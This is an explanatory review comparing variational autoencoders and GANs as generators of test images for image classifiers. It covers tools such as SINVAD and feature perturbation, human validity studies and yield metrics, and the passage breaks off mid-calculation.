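# Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks compared as generators of test images for neural networks

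## How generative models make test images, and how the images are scored

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are neural networks that learn to produce new images by training on existing ones. Software testers use both to look for mistakes in image classifiers, which are networks that give a picture a label such as "9" or "pizza". A VAE or a GAN makes each image from a list of numbers, called its latent vector, and a small change to the numbers usually gives a slightly different image. A tester can therefore start with an image that the classifier labels correctly and keep changing the numbers until the label changes. Tools that work this way date from about 2020. Since 2024, researchers have also built them on diffusion models, another kind of image generator, and have run controlled comparisons of all three. Which kind performs best depends heavily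 on how the images are scored.

### Why a test set is not enough

Developers normally check a classifier by holding back some of their labelled images as a test set and counting how many it labels correctly. This works, but an accurate classifier makes few mistakes for developers to learn from. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) tested a small digit-reading network that gets 99.04% of a 10,000-image test set right, which leaves 96 mistakes. Collecting more labelled images that represent what the classifier will meet in use is often impractical or very costly, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, so testers make images instead.

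An ordinary program can reject bad input. A square-root function, in Riccio and Tonella's example, should raise an error when it receives a negative number. An image classifier, however, accepts any image of the right size, so a classifier of animal pictures that receives a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal. A greyscale image 28 pixels on a side, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10<sup>1,888</sup> forms, nearly all of them meaningless images that look like static. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) point out in *SINVAD* that it is fairly easy to construct a noise-like image that a network labels "cheetah" with high confidence. An unrestricted search through pixel values will find many such "errors", which tell a developer very little about how the classifier will perform in use.

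One way to keep the label correct is to change a real image so little that nobody would notice. The label then almost certainly still applies, but the tests stay close to images the tester already had. Kang and colleagues proposed searching among latent vectors instead. To demonstrate this, they ran the same hill-climbing procedure twice from random starting points, once on pixel values and once on the latent vector of a VAE. Each run adjusted one number at a time towards a target score for how unusual the classifier's internal activity was. Both runs reached a similar score, but the pixel run produced static, while the VAE run produced something that looks like a digit. They judged the result by eye from example images, so the demonstration illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how well it works. The later tools all use this idea.

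Most of the studies draw on five public datasets, which differ a great deal in difficulty.

| Dataset | What the images show | Pixels | Classes | Training / held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale on black | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion items, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| SVHN | House-number digits cropped from street photographs, in colour, sometimes with neighbouring digits in view | 32 × 32 | 10 | 73,257 / 26,032 |
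| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, in colour | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Real-world objects of all kinds, in colour | usually 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 1.2 million / 50,000 |

### Variational autoencoders

A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, which developers train together. The encoder takes an image *x* and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the latent vector, so that each image corresponds to a small cloud of latent vectors. Training draws one vector *z* at random from the cloud, and the decoder *D* turns it back into an image. In the common version, the quantity that training makes as small as possible is

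$$\text{loss}(x) = \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\lVert x - D(z)\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, weighted by a constant τ. The right-hand term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the image's latent distribution with a standard normal distribution and equals ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the latent numbers. It is zero only when every mean μ is 0 and every standard deviation σ is 1.

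The two terms have opposing effects. Reconstruction alone tends to produce tiny clouds far apart, because the decoder then never mixes up two images. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes how an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the second term, can produce isolated clusters of codes with large empty regions between them. A search that entered one of those regions could not be expected to find a recognisable image there. The Kullback-Leibler term draws the clouds together around the origin until they overlap, and because the decoder receives a slightly different *z* each time the same image comes up, nearby vectors have to decode to similar images. The latent space, which is the set of all latent vectors, is then described as smooth.

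Where the clouds of two different images cover the same vector, the decoder can return only one image, and the average of the two has the smallest squared error. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this averaging as a fundamental reason for the blur in VAE images, and *Image Generation Models* (2026) also traces the blur to the squared error. For example, if a pixel is black (0) in half the images and white (1) in the other half, guessing either extreme gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing mid-grey gives 0.25, so the decoder learns grey.

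Kingma and Welling, in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), explain the blur somewhat differently. Training penalises a model heavily for treating a real image as impossible but only slightly for treating a non-existent one as possible, so a model that cannot fit the data exactly spreads its probability over too wide a range of images. They say a more flexible encoder or decoder reduces the blur. A result obtained with a plain VAE therefore need not hold for a more elaborate one, which matters when comparing model families. The VQ-VAE, for example, replaces each latent code with the nearest entry in a learned, finite codebook, and Duan and colleagues credit this design with strong performance on complex images.

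### GANs and diffusion models

A GAN has no rebuilt image to compare with an original. Its generator *G* turns a random latent vector into an image, and a second network, the discriminator *D*, receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who introduced the design, trained the two in alternation on a single quantity that one network raises and the other lowers:

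$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

"Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, the contest ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than assign every image a ½ probability of being real.

Training against a discriminator should produce sharper images. A grey smear halfway between two digits is a good answer under squared error, but a discriminator can easily tell it from a real digit. Goodfellow's own *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that people generally regard GAN images as better, but calls this a subjective opinion because there is no good way to measure quality. It also says that it is difficult to credit any single aspect of the design.

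The typical defect of a GAN is mode collapse, in which many different latent vectors produce the same image or a few variants of it. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that this happens if the generator trains for too long without the discriminator being updated. In his 2016 tutorial on GANs, Goodfellow describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. With partial collapse, a tester might get clear images of digits but in only a few styles of handwriting.

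Training a diffusion model involves adding random noise to images over many steps until only noise remains, and teaching a network to undo those steps. To make a new image, the model starts with noise and removes it little by little. Many current versions do this in the latent space of an autoencoder instead of on the pixels, which reduces the computation needed, as Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) explain in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*. The amount of computation is still their main weakness. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) described a three-way conflict between image quality, coverage of the data and speed, in which GANs give up coverage. The hybrid of diffusion model and GAN it proposed needs as few as two denoising steps and ran about 2,000 times faster than one standard way of sampling from a diffusion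 model.

### What the designs lead one to expect

For testing, an important difference between VAEs and GANs is where the starting latent vector and its image, usually called the seed, come from. A VAE has an encoder, so the tester can encode a real image from the test set, whose label somebody has already checked. However, the classifier then receives the decoder's reconstruction, and may misclassify it before the search begins if it is badly blurred.

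An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so it has no direct way to find the latent vector of a given photograph. Instead, the tester samples a random vector, usually for a conditional generator, which also receives the class of image to produce. The seed's label is correct only if the generator produced the class the tester requested. Text-to-image diffusion models work in much the same way, using random noise and a written prompt.

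A VAE should therefore respond predictably to small changes in the latent vector, and should do well on simple images but worse on more detailed ones. A GAN should produce clearer but less varied images. Its latent space can also be smooth, even though no term in the training enforces this. Goodfellow and colleagues showed digits changing gradually from one into another along a straight line between two latent vectors.

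### The search

A test generator combines a generative model with a search procedure. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, describe a search that works with any of the three families.

Take a seed that shows a 9. The generator produces its image, and the classifier under test returns a score for each of the ten digits, with the scores adding up to one. If 9 does not come top, the tester discards the seed. Suppose that 9 scores 0.97 and the runner-up, 4, scores 0.02. The search tries to shrink the gap between the expected label, 9, and its best rival, which starts at 0.95. It makes a batch of altered latent vectors by the rule

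$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \delta\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve and δ, the perturbation step, sets the size of the change. The generator decodes each altered vector, the classifier scores the images, and the search keeps the vectors with the smallest gaps. It then splices pairs of them at a random point, adds fresh noise and repeats. When a round brings no improvement the step doubles, and after an improvement it returns to its original size. A latent number that strays outside the range observed during the generator's training goes back to the nearest limit, which helps to keep the images recognisable. Some rounds later 9 might score 0.46 and 4 might score 0.49. The gap is now negative, the label has changed, and the search stops and returns the image. If the permitted number of rounds runs out first, the seed has produced nothing.

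Duan and colleagues' tool instead moves the seed's vector only once, part of the way towards the vector of an image from another class.

No step in such a loop checks whether the image still shows a 9. The gap closes when the classifier can barely distinguish a 9 from a 4, and people may well find the same image ambiguous, so the loop can turn 9s into 4s as well as produce errors.

### What became of the 9

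Suppose the search has returned three images, all from seeds that showed a 9, and the classifier labels each of them a 4. The first has a slightly cramped loop, but anybody would read it as a 9, so the tester has found a real error. In the second, the loop has opened at the top and people read a 4. The classifier is right and the expected label no longer fits, so counting the image as an error would blame the classifier for a change the generator made. The third is a tangle of strokes that nobody takes for a digit, so no label could be correct. Maryam and colleagues print three real examples of this kind.

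All three count as *failures*, because a failure is any generated image whose label from the classifier differs from the expected one. Telling the three apart requires human judgment or an automatic substitute for it.

An image is *valid* if people can recognise it as belonging to some class of the task. Riccio and Tonella, who define validity this way, distinguish it from realism because a digitally altered photograph of a dog can look unreal and still clearly show an animal. A valid image has *label preservation* if people still give it the expected label. The cramped 9 and the new 4 are both valid, but only the cramped 9 keeps its label. A failure is a usable test if the image is valid and keeps its label.

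Papers count failures differently. Weissl and colleagues define a failure as disagreement with the image's true label, which excludes the new 4. Duan and colleagues count any image on which the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the seed and, in a separate experiment, any image on which two classifiers disagree. They state that such inconsistencies do not prove a mistake. Failure counts from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

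### Yield

An attempted seed has to pass four points before it becomes a usable test. The classifier must label the seed correctly, the search must find a failure, people must find the image valid, and they must still give it the expected label. The number of usable tests per 100 attempted seeds, the yield, is therefore a product:

yield = 100 × (share of seeds accepted) × (share of those that lead to a failure) × (share of failures that are valid) × (share of valid failures that keep their label)

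The invented figures below follow 100 seeds through each of three imaginary generators. The percentages give the share that survived from the column before.

| | Seeds accepted | Failures | Valid | Label kept (yield) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 40 (40%) | 12 (30%) |
| Generator B | 90 (90%) | 45 (50%) | 36 (80%) | **27** (75%) |
| Generator C | 20 (20%) | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |

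A paper that counted failures would rank A first by a wide margin. One that reported the percentage of failures that were valid, or the percentage of valid failures that kept their label, would rank C first, though C's percentages come from few seeds. B produces the most usable tests, even though it leads on none of the four rates. The order could change if the tester had a fixed amount of computer time instead of a fixed number of seeds, since a slow generator would get through fewer attempts.

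Yield also doesn't account for repetition. B's 27 tests might be 27 versions of the same cramped 9, in which case a developer would learn about as much from one of them. *Diversity* scores measure how much the tests vary, either in appearance or in the errors they cause. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measures diversity of appearance with LPIPS, a standard perceptual measure of how different two images look, averaged over every pair of images that people have accepted as valid. Duan and colleagues measure diversity of errors by counting the distinct wrong labels that the tests from one seed provoke. Tests can score high on appearance but low on errors, since the network might label twenty very different-looking 9s all as 4.

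Diversity tends to conflict with validity. Many GANs offer a setting called truncation, which moves every latent vector some way towards the average one:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here *w* is the latent vector, w̄ is its average, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. As ψ falls, the images typically become more realistic and more alike, so the same GAN can get different validity and diversity scores at different values of ψ.

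## 2020 to 2021: the first tools, each built on one generator

The researchers who built the first tools did not think the kind of generator mattered much. Kang and colleagues (2020) searched the latent space of a VAE and said a GAN would also work. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) used a GAN and called a VAE a perfectly suitable replacement, provided its images were good enough. Neither group tested both kinds. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) tested both on a network that steers a drone. The VAE led to three times as many violations as the GAN, though there are good reasons not to read much into that difference.

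### SINVAD: searching a VAE's latent space

Kang and colleagues' tool, SINVAD, starts with a real image from the test set, which the encoder turns into a latent vector. For MNIST the vector has 400 numbers. The tool makes a first batch of variants by adding a random amount, drawn from a standard bell curve, to every number. The decoder turns each variant into an image *i*, the classifier *N* labels it, and a fitness function decides which variants survive:

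$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N(i) = N(i_0) \\ \lvert E(i) - E(i_0)\rvert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *i*<sub>0</sub> is the seed, *E* is the encoder, and lower scores are better. A variant with a new label is scored by its distance from the seed in latent space, while one that keeps the seed's label gets the worst possible score. The search then applies selection, splicing and fresh noise in the usual way. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), an extended version of the 2020 paper, added a step that identifies which latent numbers matter and returns others to their original values. This made the search much faster.

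The search described earlier moves gradually from the seed towards another class, whereas SINVAD starts with a large jump and then works back towards the seed. Adding Gaussian noise to the latent vector's 400 numbers moves it by about √400 = 20, which is as far as a typical random latent vector lies from the origin. If none of the resulting variants falls in another class, they all score infinity and the search can't rank them. Once some do, later generations move closer to the seed and end up just across the class border.

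SINVAD's images lie very close to the classifier's decision boundary. Kang and colleagues measured the gap between the classifier's two highest class probabilities, which is near 1 when the classifier is confident. On MNIST, the gap averaged 0.996 for ordinary test images and 0.064 for SINVAD's. On ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, it fell from 0.195 to 0.042.

By changing the fitness function, a tester can put the same search to other uses. One is to look for images on which two classifiers disagree. If *c* is the label that the second classifier, *N′*, gives the seed, the 2020 version scores an image at infinity when *N* also answers *c*, and otherwise at

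$$f(i) = \big(2 + N_c(i) - N'_c(i)\big)\,\lvert E(i) - E(i_0)\rvert$$

where the subscript marks the probability that each classifier gives to *c*. The bracket lies between 1 and 3, and is smallest when *N′* is certain of *c* and *N* rules it out. Kang and colleagues tried this on SVHN with a nine-layer network of their own and VGG-19, a standard larger one. They suggested that if many of the resulting images had grey backgrounds, for example, a developer might infer that one network handles grey backgrounds badly. But they printed only a few example images and called the results "far from conclusive". The abstract of the 2024 article still lists this use, but none of the article's experiments covers it.

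Another use of SINVAD is to name a target class and count how often the search reaches it. Kang and colleagues mixed up a growing share of the training labels for pairs of digits that classifiers rarely confuse, such as 0 and 1, and trained a new classifier at each level. Up to 10%, SINVAD's success rate on the affected pair had an average correlation of 0.877 with the share of mixed-up labels, compared with 0.525 for the error rate on the ordinary test set. On ImageNet-32 the figures were 0.829 and 0.454. From 20% upwards, the two measures tracked the mislabelling about equally well. This use of the tool is promising, partly because the developer looks only at how often the search succeeds, so it doesn't depend on any single image being a fair test.

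### What people made of SINVAD's images

The 2024 article includes a large human study, on MNIST and on EMNIST, a similar dataset of handwritten letters. For each dataset Kang and colleagues took 100 seeds and ran SINVAD on them. They then used two well-known methods that alter pixels directly to push the same seeds to the border between the same two classes. About 300 crowd workers per dataset each rated 33 images, including three unaltered ones. Workers didn't say whether an image looked real. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much it resembled each of the two classes, and the researchers computed

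confusion score = 5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|

An obvious 7 might get 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", which gives a confusion score of 1. An image halfway between a 7 and a 9 might get 3 for each, which gives the maximum confusion score of 5.

SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four versions in 55% of the MNIST comparisons and 58% of the EMNIST ones. Workers also spent longest on SINVAD's images, at 7.2 seconds each on MNIST, compared with 6.1 for real digits. To check that the images weren't meaningless, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings together. Static should score about 1 on each rating, for a total of 2. On MNIST, SINVAD's images averaged 6.12 and real ones 6.24, and the difference between SINVAD's images and real ones was not significant on either dataset.

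Kang and colleagues argue that a search confined to realistic images can fool a good classifier only by finding a truly ambiguous image, so confused raters are a sign that the latent space matches human perception. This is reasonable, and the summed ratings do suggest that the images look like digits. But the sums can't show that the images make good tests, because a clear 7 (5 + 1) and an even blend of 7 and 9 (3 + 3) both add up to 6. The study offers some evidence of validity, but the blends raise doubts about label preservation.

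### How good the VAE has to be

Kang and colleagues also measured how many seeds become unusable because a VAE reconstructs them poorly. They passed test images through VAEs of different designs and checked whether a classifier could still label the results correctly.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, almost any VAE design worked as long as the latent vector had at least about ten numbers. With fewer, the VAEs reconstructed unusual images as something else. For example, one oddly written 7 became a 3, a 9 or a 4, depending on the VAE. Accuracy levelled off as the vector grew, then began to fall once the vector had more numbers than the image had pixels (784). Fully connected layers did slightly better than convolutional layers, which are the usual choice for images. The article recommends a simple VAE for simple images, and a short vector once accuracy has levelled off, because a smaller space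 is quicker to search.

More complex images need a much stronger model. A classifier for ten ImageNet-32 classes got 67.4% of the original images right, 59.5% after a very deep VAE rebuilt them, and only 32.6% after a simple VAE did. A tester using the simple VAE would therefore lose about half of the usable seeds before the search began. Training the deep model can take up to 99 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Kang and colleagues used a ready-made copy.

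### Changing a GAN from the inside

Dunn and colleagues worked with BigGAN, a conditional generator that produces ImageNet pictures 512 pixels on a side. Their method, which later papers call feature perturbation, doesn't stop at the latent vector. A generator like BigGAN builds a picture in stages, and the method adjusts the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, known as activations. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, set out the full procedure. If *g*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th layer and *a*<sub>k</sub> its output, the altered generator computes

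$$a_k = g_k(a_{k-1}) + \sigma_k \odot p_k$$

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the change, σ<sub>k</sub> holds the standard deviation of each activation, measured beforehand, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The scaling matters because a change of 0.5 is modest for an activation that normally runs from −1 to 1, and enormous for one that runs from −0.1 to 0.1. It doesn't confine any single activation to its usual range. What protects the label is a cap on the total size of all the changes together. The cap starts at 1 and grows by 3% plus 0.1 after every step, which takes it to about 16 after 50 steps and 80 after 100. The search stops at the first success, so it tends to find a small change.

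Altering the generator's early layers changes broad features such as the shape and position of an object, while altering its late layers changes texture and fine edges. In their 2021 experiments, Dunn and colleagues altered only the first six of 18 layers.

SINVAD searches by trying random variations and needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas Dunn and colleagues compute a gradient through the classifier and the generator to find how to adjust every activation at once, which requires access to the classifier's internals. Their target is also harder to meet, because the classifier must give one particular wrong label by a set margin over all others. One test took 0.8 minutes on average.

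In the 2020 paper, five judges voted on whether each seed showed the class requested from BigGAN, and then on whether the altered image still did. They could also answer that an image was unclear or meaningless. In a typical experiment they voted on 192 seeds and rejected 53, or 28%, even though the classifier had already given all of them the requested label. The 2021 paper cites these experiments as showing that the generator consistently produces the right class, which is hard to reconcile with a 28% rejection rate. It also reports that about 80% of the altered images kept their label. If 72% of seeds are accepted and 80% of labels are kept, 100 seeds would give roughly 58 usable tests, assuming that every search succeeds and leaving out seeds that the classifier got wrong.

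### What the GAN tests found

To test whether the method could find known faults, Dunn and colleagues planted some by retraining classifiers on biased pictures. One network, for example, told palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear. They then generated 200 tests for each network, half in each direction, and judged for themselves how many visibly showed the planted rule, such as a palace that the network relabelled a castle as the sky clouded over.

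| Classes | Planted rule | Tests showing it, first class to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp / volcano | Strong or weak colour | 94% | 88% |
| Orange / lemon | Leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |
| Wolf / husky | Snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace / castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen / monitor | Switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
| German shepherd / golden retriever | Tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
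| Screwdriver / ballpoint pen | Sloping down or up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug / cup | Handle on right or left | 15% | 16% |

Small pixel changes could not have revealed any of these rules, since they can't turn snow into grass. Dunn and colleagues think the numbers were low in some cases because the network may have learned a different shortcut from the intended one, and in others because the generator couldn't make the necessary change. BigGAN could easily remove the leaves around an orange, but it was probably unlikely to produce a lemon surrounded by leaves. A GAN's coverage is incomplete, so even the best search will miss faults that depend on pictures the GAN can't make.

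The method also produced at least 200 failures for every pair of classes on EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. To check whether these failures exposed the same weaknesses as pixel changes do, Dunn and colleagues gave both kinds of test to two other classifiers that had been trained to resist pixel changes. The two classifiers correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the pixel tests, close to their 58% and 55% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 27% and 24% of the GAN tests.

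Some of that gap may arise because some GAN images no longer show the expected class. If a fifth of them don't, the true accuracies could be as high as 34% and 30%, which still leaves a wide gap. But in a repeat of the comparison with tests made for ResNet50, an older classifier, the scores were 36% and 32% on pixel tests and 25% and 22% on GAN tests. The same correction would shrink that difference to about five points.

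The choice of layers can even reverse which classifier looks better. In the 2020 paper, Dunn and colleagues recorded the average size of change needed to produce the chosen error. In the first six layers, the average was 33 and 29 for the two classifiers trained against pixel changes, and 97 and 89 for EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet50. In the last six layers, it was 141 and 102 for the specially trained pair, and 24 and 7 for the other two.

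### The first direct comparison

Toledo and colleagues attached a generative model to the front of the network under test, forming one longer network that took a latent vector as input. Existing tools for finding rule violations could then run unmodified on the combined network, and every violation they found would correspond to an image the generator could make.

Most of the experiments in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* used VAEs and Fashion-MNIST, but one compared a VAE with a GAN. It tested DroNet, a network that takes a 200 × 200 black-and-white camera image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision for a small drone. The images had no expected labels, so the paper used ten rules, listed in its appendix, to limit how sharply the drone may turn when a collision is unlikely. For example, if the predicted probability is at most 0.1, the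 steering angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The limit widens in stages to 90 degrees as the probability rises.

Both generators used latent vectors of 512 numbers and were trained on DroNet's own images. The VAE had fully connected layers, and the GAN was a DCGAN, an early convolutional design. The same gradient-based search ran five times on each rule, for up to one hour per run.

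| | No generator | VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a violation (of 50) | 50 | 28 | 9 |
| Rules violated (of 10) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Median time to find one | 321 s | 146 s | 259 s |

The times varied so much that the differences between them were not significant. Without a generator, the search found images that broke every rule, but they looked like random noise. Both generators gave images with recognisable structure, such as roads, trees and horizons. Toledo and colleagues noted that the VAE's images were blurrier, while the GAN's images had sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features.

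The study had no human raters, so it measured quality by a similarity score. A separate reference model rebuilt each image 100 times, and the score was the average resemblance between the image and its copies. Images found with either generator scored at least 0.42, and those found without one never exceeded 0.11. This is good evidence that both kinds of generator keep the search away from images that look like static, but the score is a poor way to choose between them because the reference model was a VAE. A VAE might be expected to rebuild a blurry image more faithfully than a sharp one. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments, images made with a small VAE tended to score higher than the median real test image, so the score evidently reflects something other than realism. Later checkers that use VAEs to filter out invalid images raise a similar concern.

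The count of 28 against 9 is also hard to interpret. The GAN may have covered too few kinds of scene, as the scarcity of road features suggests. DroNet may have behaved better on sharp images than on blurred ones, in which case some of the VAE's violations reflect the blur. Or the search may have had more trouble following gradients through the GAN.

There was also only one model of each kind, and Toledo and colleagues' own results show that this matters. They trained 90 VAEs on Fashion-MNIST, varying the length of the latent vector and the number and size of the layers. Out of a possible 1,500 violations for each vector length, the search found between 866 and 1,306. With a single VAE, letting each latent number be up to 1.25 from zero instead of 0.25 increased the count from 25 to 95. Settings within one family could thus change the count almost fourfold, more than the difference between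 the VAE and the GAN on DroNet.

### Why the question stayed open

Comparing SINVAD with feature perturbation across papers is harder still, because almost nothing matches.

| | SINVAD | Feature perturbation | DroNet comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | VAE | GAN | One of each |
| Main images | Small, mostly digits, letters and clothing | ImageNet at 512 × 512 | Drone camera at 200 × 200 |
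| What the search changes | Latent vector | Activations in several layers | Latent vector |
| Search method | Random variation and selection | Gradient | Gradient |
| Goal | Any new label, as near the seed as possible | One chosen wrong label, by a margin | A broken steering rule |
| Judged by | Crowd workers, on resemblance to two classes | Five judges, on whether the class is right | A VAE's similarity score |

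The difference in goals is easy to overlook. SINVAD's fitness function pulls every image back to the border between two classes, and would do the same with a GAN instead of a VAE. If people find its images ambiguous, the cause may be the search rather than the generator. Likewise, the 80% label preservation rate that Dunn and colleagues report is partly due to a cap that grows slowly. They say a tighter limit would raise the rate but take more computing time.

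The images differ just as much. A plain VAE is good enough for MNIST but loses half the seeds on ImageNet-32, so a result on digits is weak evidence about photographs. Riccio and Tonella later had the same human assessors judge both tools' images, which removed the difference in scoring, but each generator was still paired with its own search.

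## 2022 to 2023: the first comparison rated by people

Kang et al. and Dunn et al. had each asked people about images from their own tool, but the questions and images differed. Riccio and Tonella showed images from both tools and three others to a single pool of 220 people. Most raters recognised most of the images as digits or real objects. On the two datasets of digits, however, they often read a different digit from the one the tool had started with.

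### How the study worked

The three other tools use no generative model and serve here only as a baseline. DeepXplore brightens or darkens a whole image, or alters patches of it. DLFuzz adds faint noise. DeepJanus turns a digit into a set of curves, moves the points that control them, and redraws the digit.

Each tool produced 100 failures on MNIST, 100 on SVHN and 20 on ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella left out of the ImageNet tests because they found no good way to describe photographs as curves. To save computing time, they gave every seed the same expected label, "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. They also rebuilt each network in PyTorch and copied its weights across so that every tool tested the same classifiers, since some tools use the TensorFlow software framework and others use PyTorch.

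SINVAD used a VAE on MNIST and SVHN. Feature perturbation used a GAN throughout. For the digits, this was a small GAN that Riccio and Tonella retrained for SVHN, and for ImageNet it was BigGAN. SINVAD did not originally cover full-size ImageNet pictures, so Riccio and Tonella connected it to BigGAN as well.

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. For each digit image, they chose one of the ten classes or answered that the image didn't show a digit. ImageNet has too many classes to list, so the choices for its images were "pizza", the label the classifier had given, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Two workers judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella left out any image on which the workers disagreed.

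This question suits testing better than the resemblance ratings in SINVAD's human study because a worker has to choose a label. One answer shows both whether the image is valid and whether it keeps its label.

The study covers only the last two of the four steps that make up yield. Riccio and Tonella didn't limit how long a tool could run, because they were interested in validity rather than efficiency. Their results therefore don't show how many seeds a tool would use to produce 100 failures.

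### Recognisable digits, but often the wrong ones

In the table below, "valid" is a percentage of the failures and "label kept" a percentage of the valid ones.

| | MNIST: valid | Label kept | SVHN: valid | Label kept | ImageNet: valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature perturbation | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| *DeepXplore* | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
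| *DLFuzz* | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| *DeepJanus* | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

On MNIST, the VAE tool and the GAN tool did equally well. People recognised almost every image as a digit, but more than four in ten no longer looked to them like the original 5. Rater error doesn't explain this, since the raters read nearly all of DLFuzz's images as 5s.

One likely reason is that the MNIST classifier is accurate. Riccio and Tonella cite their earlier human study, in which generated failures were more likely to be invalid when the classifier under test was high quality. The same reasoning could apply to labels. If a network makes few real mistakes on images near a given 5, a search that continues until the prediction changes may have to turn the 5 into something else.

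On SVHN, SINVAD had higher validity than feature perturbation, at 90% to 81%, but that difference could easily be chance. Excluding disagreements between raters, 67 of SINVAD's 74 images were valid, against 61 of feature perturbation's 75. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.16. The difference in labels is far too large for chance, since the percentages correspond to about 6 of SINVAD's 67 valid images and 28 of feature perturbation's 61.

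SINVAD was thus making convincing house numbers that showed the wrong digit. One image, for example, started as a 5 but looked like a 1 to the raters. Two automatic validity checkers accepted all of its SVHN images.

The next table follows the same images through both questions. The last column is an estimate from the published percentages.

| | Images the two raters agreed on | Valid | Valid and label kept |
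|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SINVAD (VAE) | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| MNIST, feature perturbation (GAN) | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| SVHN, SINVAD (VAE) | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| SVHN, feature perturbation (GAN) | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| ImageNet, SINVAD (GAN) | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| ImageNet, feature perturbation (GAN) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

### Was it the VAE?

The better result for GANs on SVHN may partly reflect the tools' different aims. Kang and colleagues wanted images whose class is unclear even to people, so some of SINVAD's images would lose their intended label with any generator. If an image lies halfway between a 5 and a 6, people should call it a 5 about half the time, which is close to SINVAD's 58% on MNIST. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain its 9% on SVHN, where most of the images must have gone well past the halfway point.

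Another difference is that feature perturbation relies on a conditional generator. Dunn and colleagues specify the class the GAN should generate, such as a 5, and keep it fixed while the search alters the activations. SINVAD's VAE isn't given a class, so its images need not stay in the original one. Kang and colleagues remark that generators which produce a specific class make it difficult to create confusing images. The gap on SVHN may therefore have more to do with conditioning than with the choice between a VAE and a GAN, and a conditional VAE might have closed some of it. But conditioning can't fully explain the results, because it gave feature perturbation no advantage on MNIST.

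The SVHN figures also lack a baseline, because Riccio and Tonella report no ratings for the unaltered seeds. People may misread some of these small photographs anyway, so it isn't possible to tell which labels were lost in the search. Even DLFuzz, which makes only slight changes, kept just 50% of its labels, and feature perturbation's 46% looks respectable by comparison.

Some of the generative tools' seed images may not have matched their labels even before the search began, if the classifier accepted a blurred VAE reconstruction or a GAN image of the wrong digit.

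### The same generator, different results

The comparison on ImageNet is cleaner because both tools used BigGAN, had to generate images of pizzas, and tested the same classifier. If the quality of the tests depended only on the generator, the two tools should have done about equally well.

The raters recognised all 20 of the images from feature perturbation and called every one a pizza. For SINVAD, they agreed on only ten of the 20 images. They accepted six of those ten, five of them as pizzas, and rejected the other four. Riccio and Tonella describe images of the rejected kind as an incoherent patchwork of unrelated elements.

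The samples are small, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Taking the two tools together, the raters agreed on 30 images and rejected four, all of them SINVAD's. If the tools were equally good, the probability that all four rejections would fall among SINVAD's ten images is
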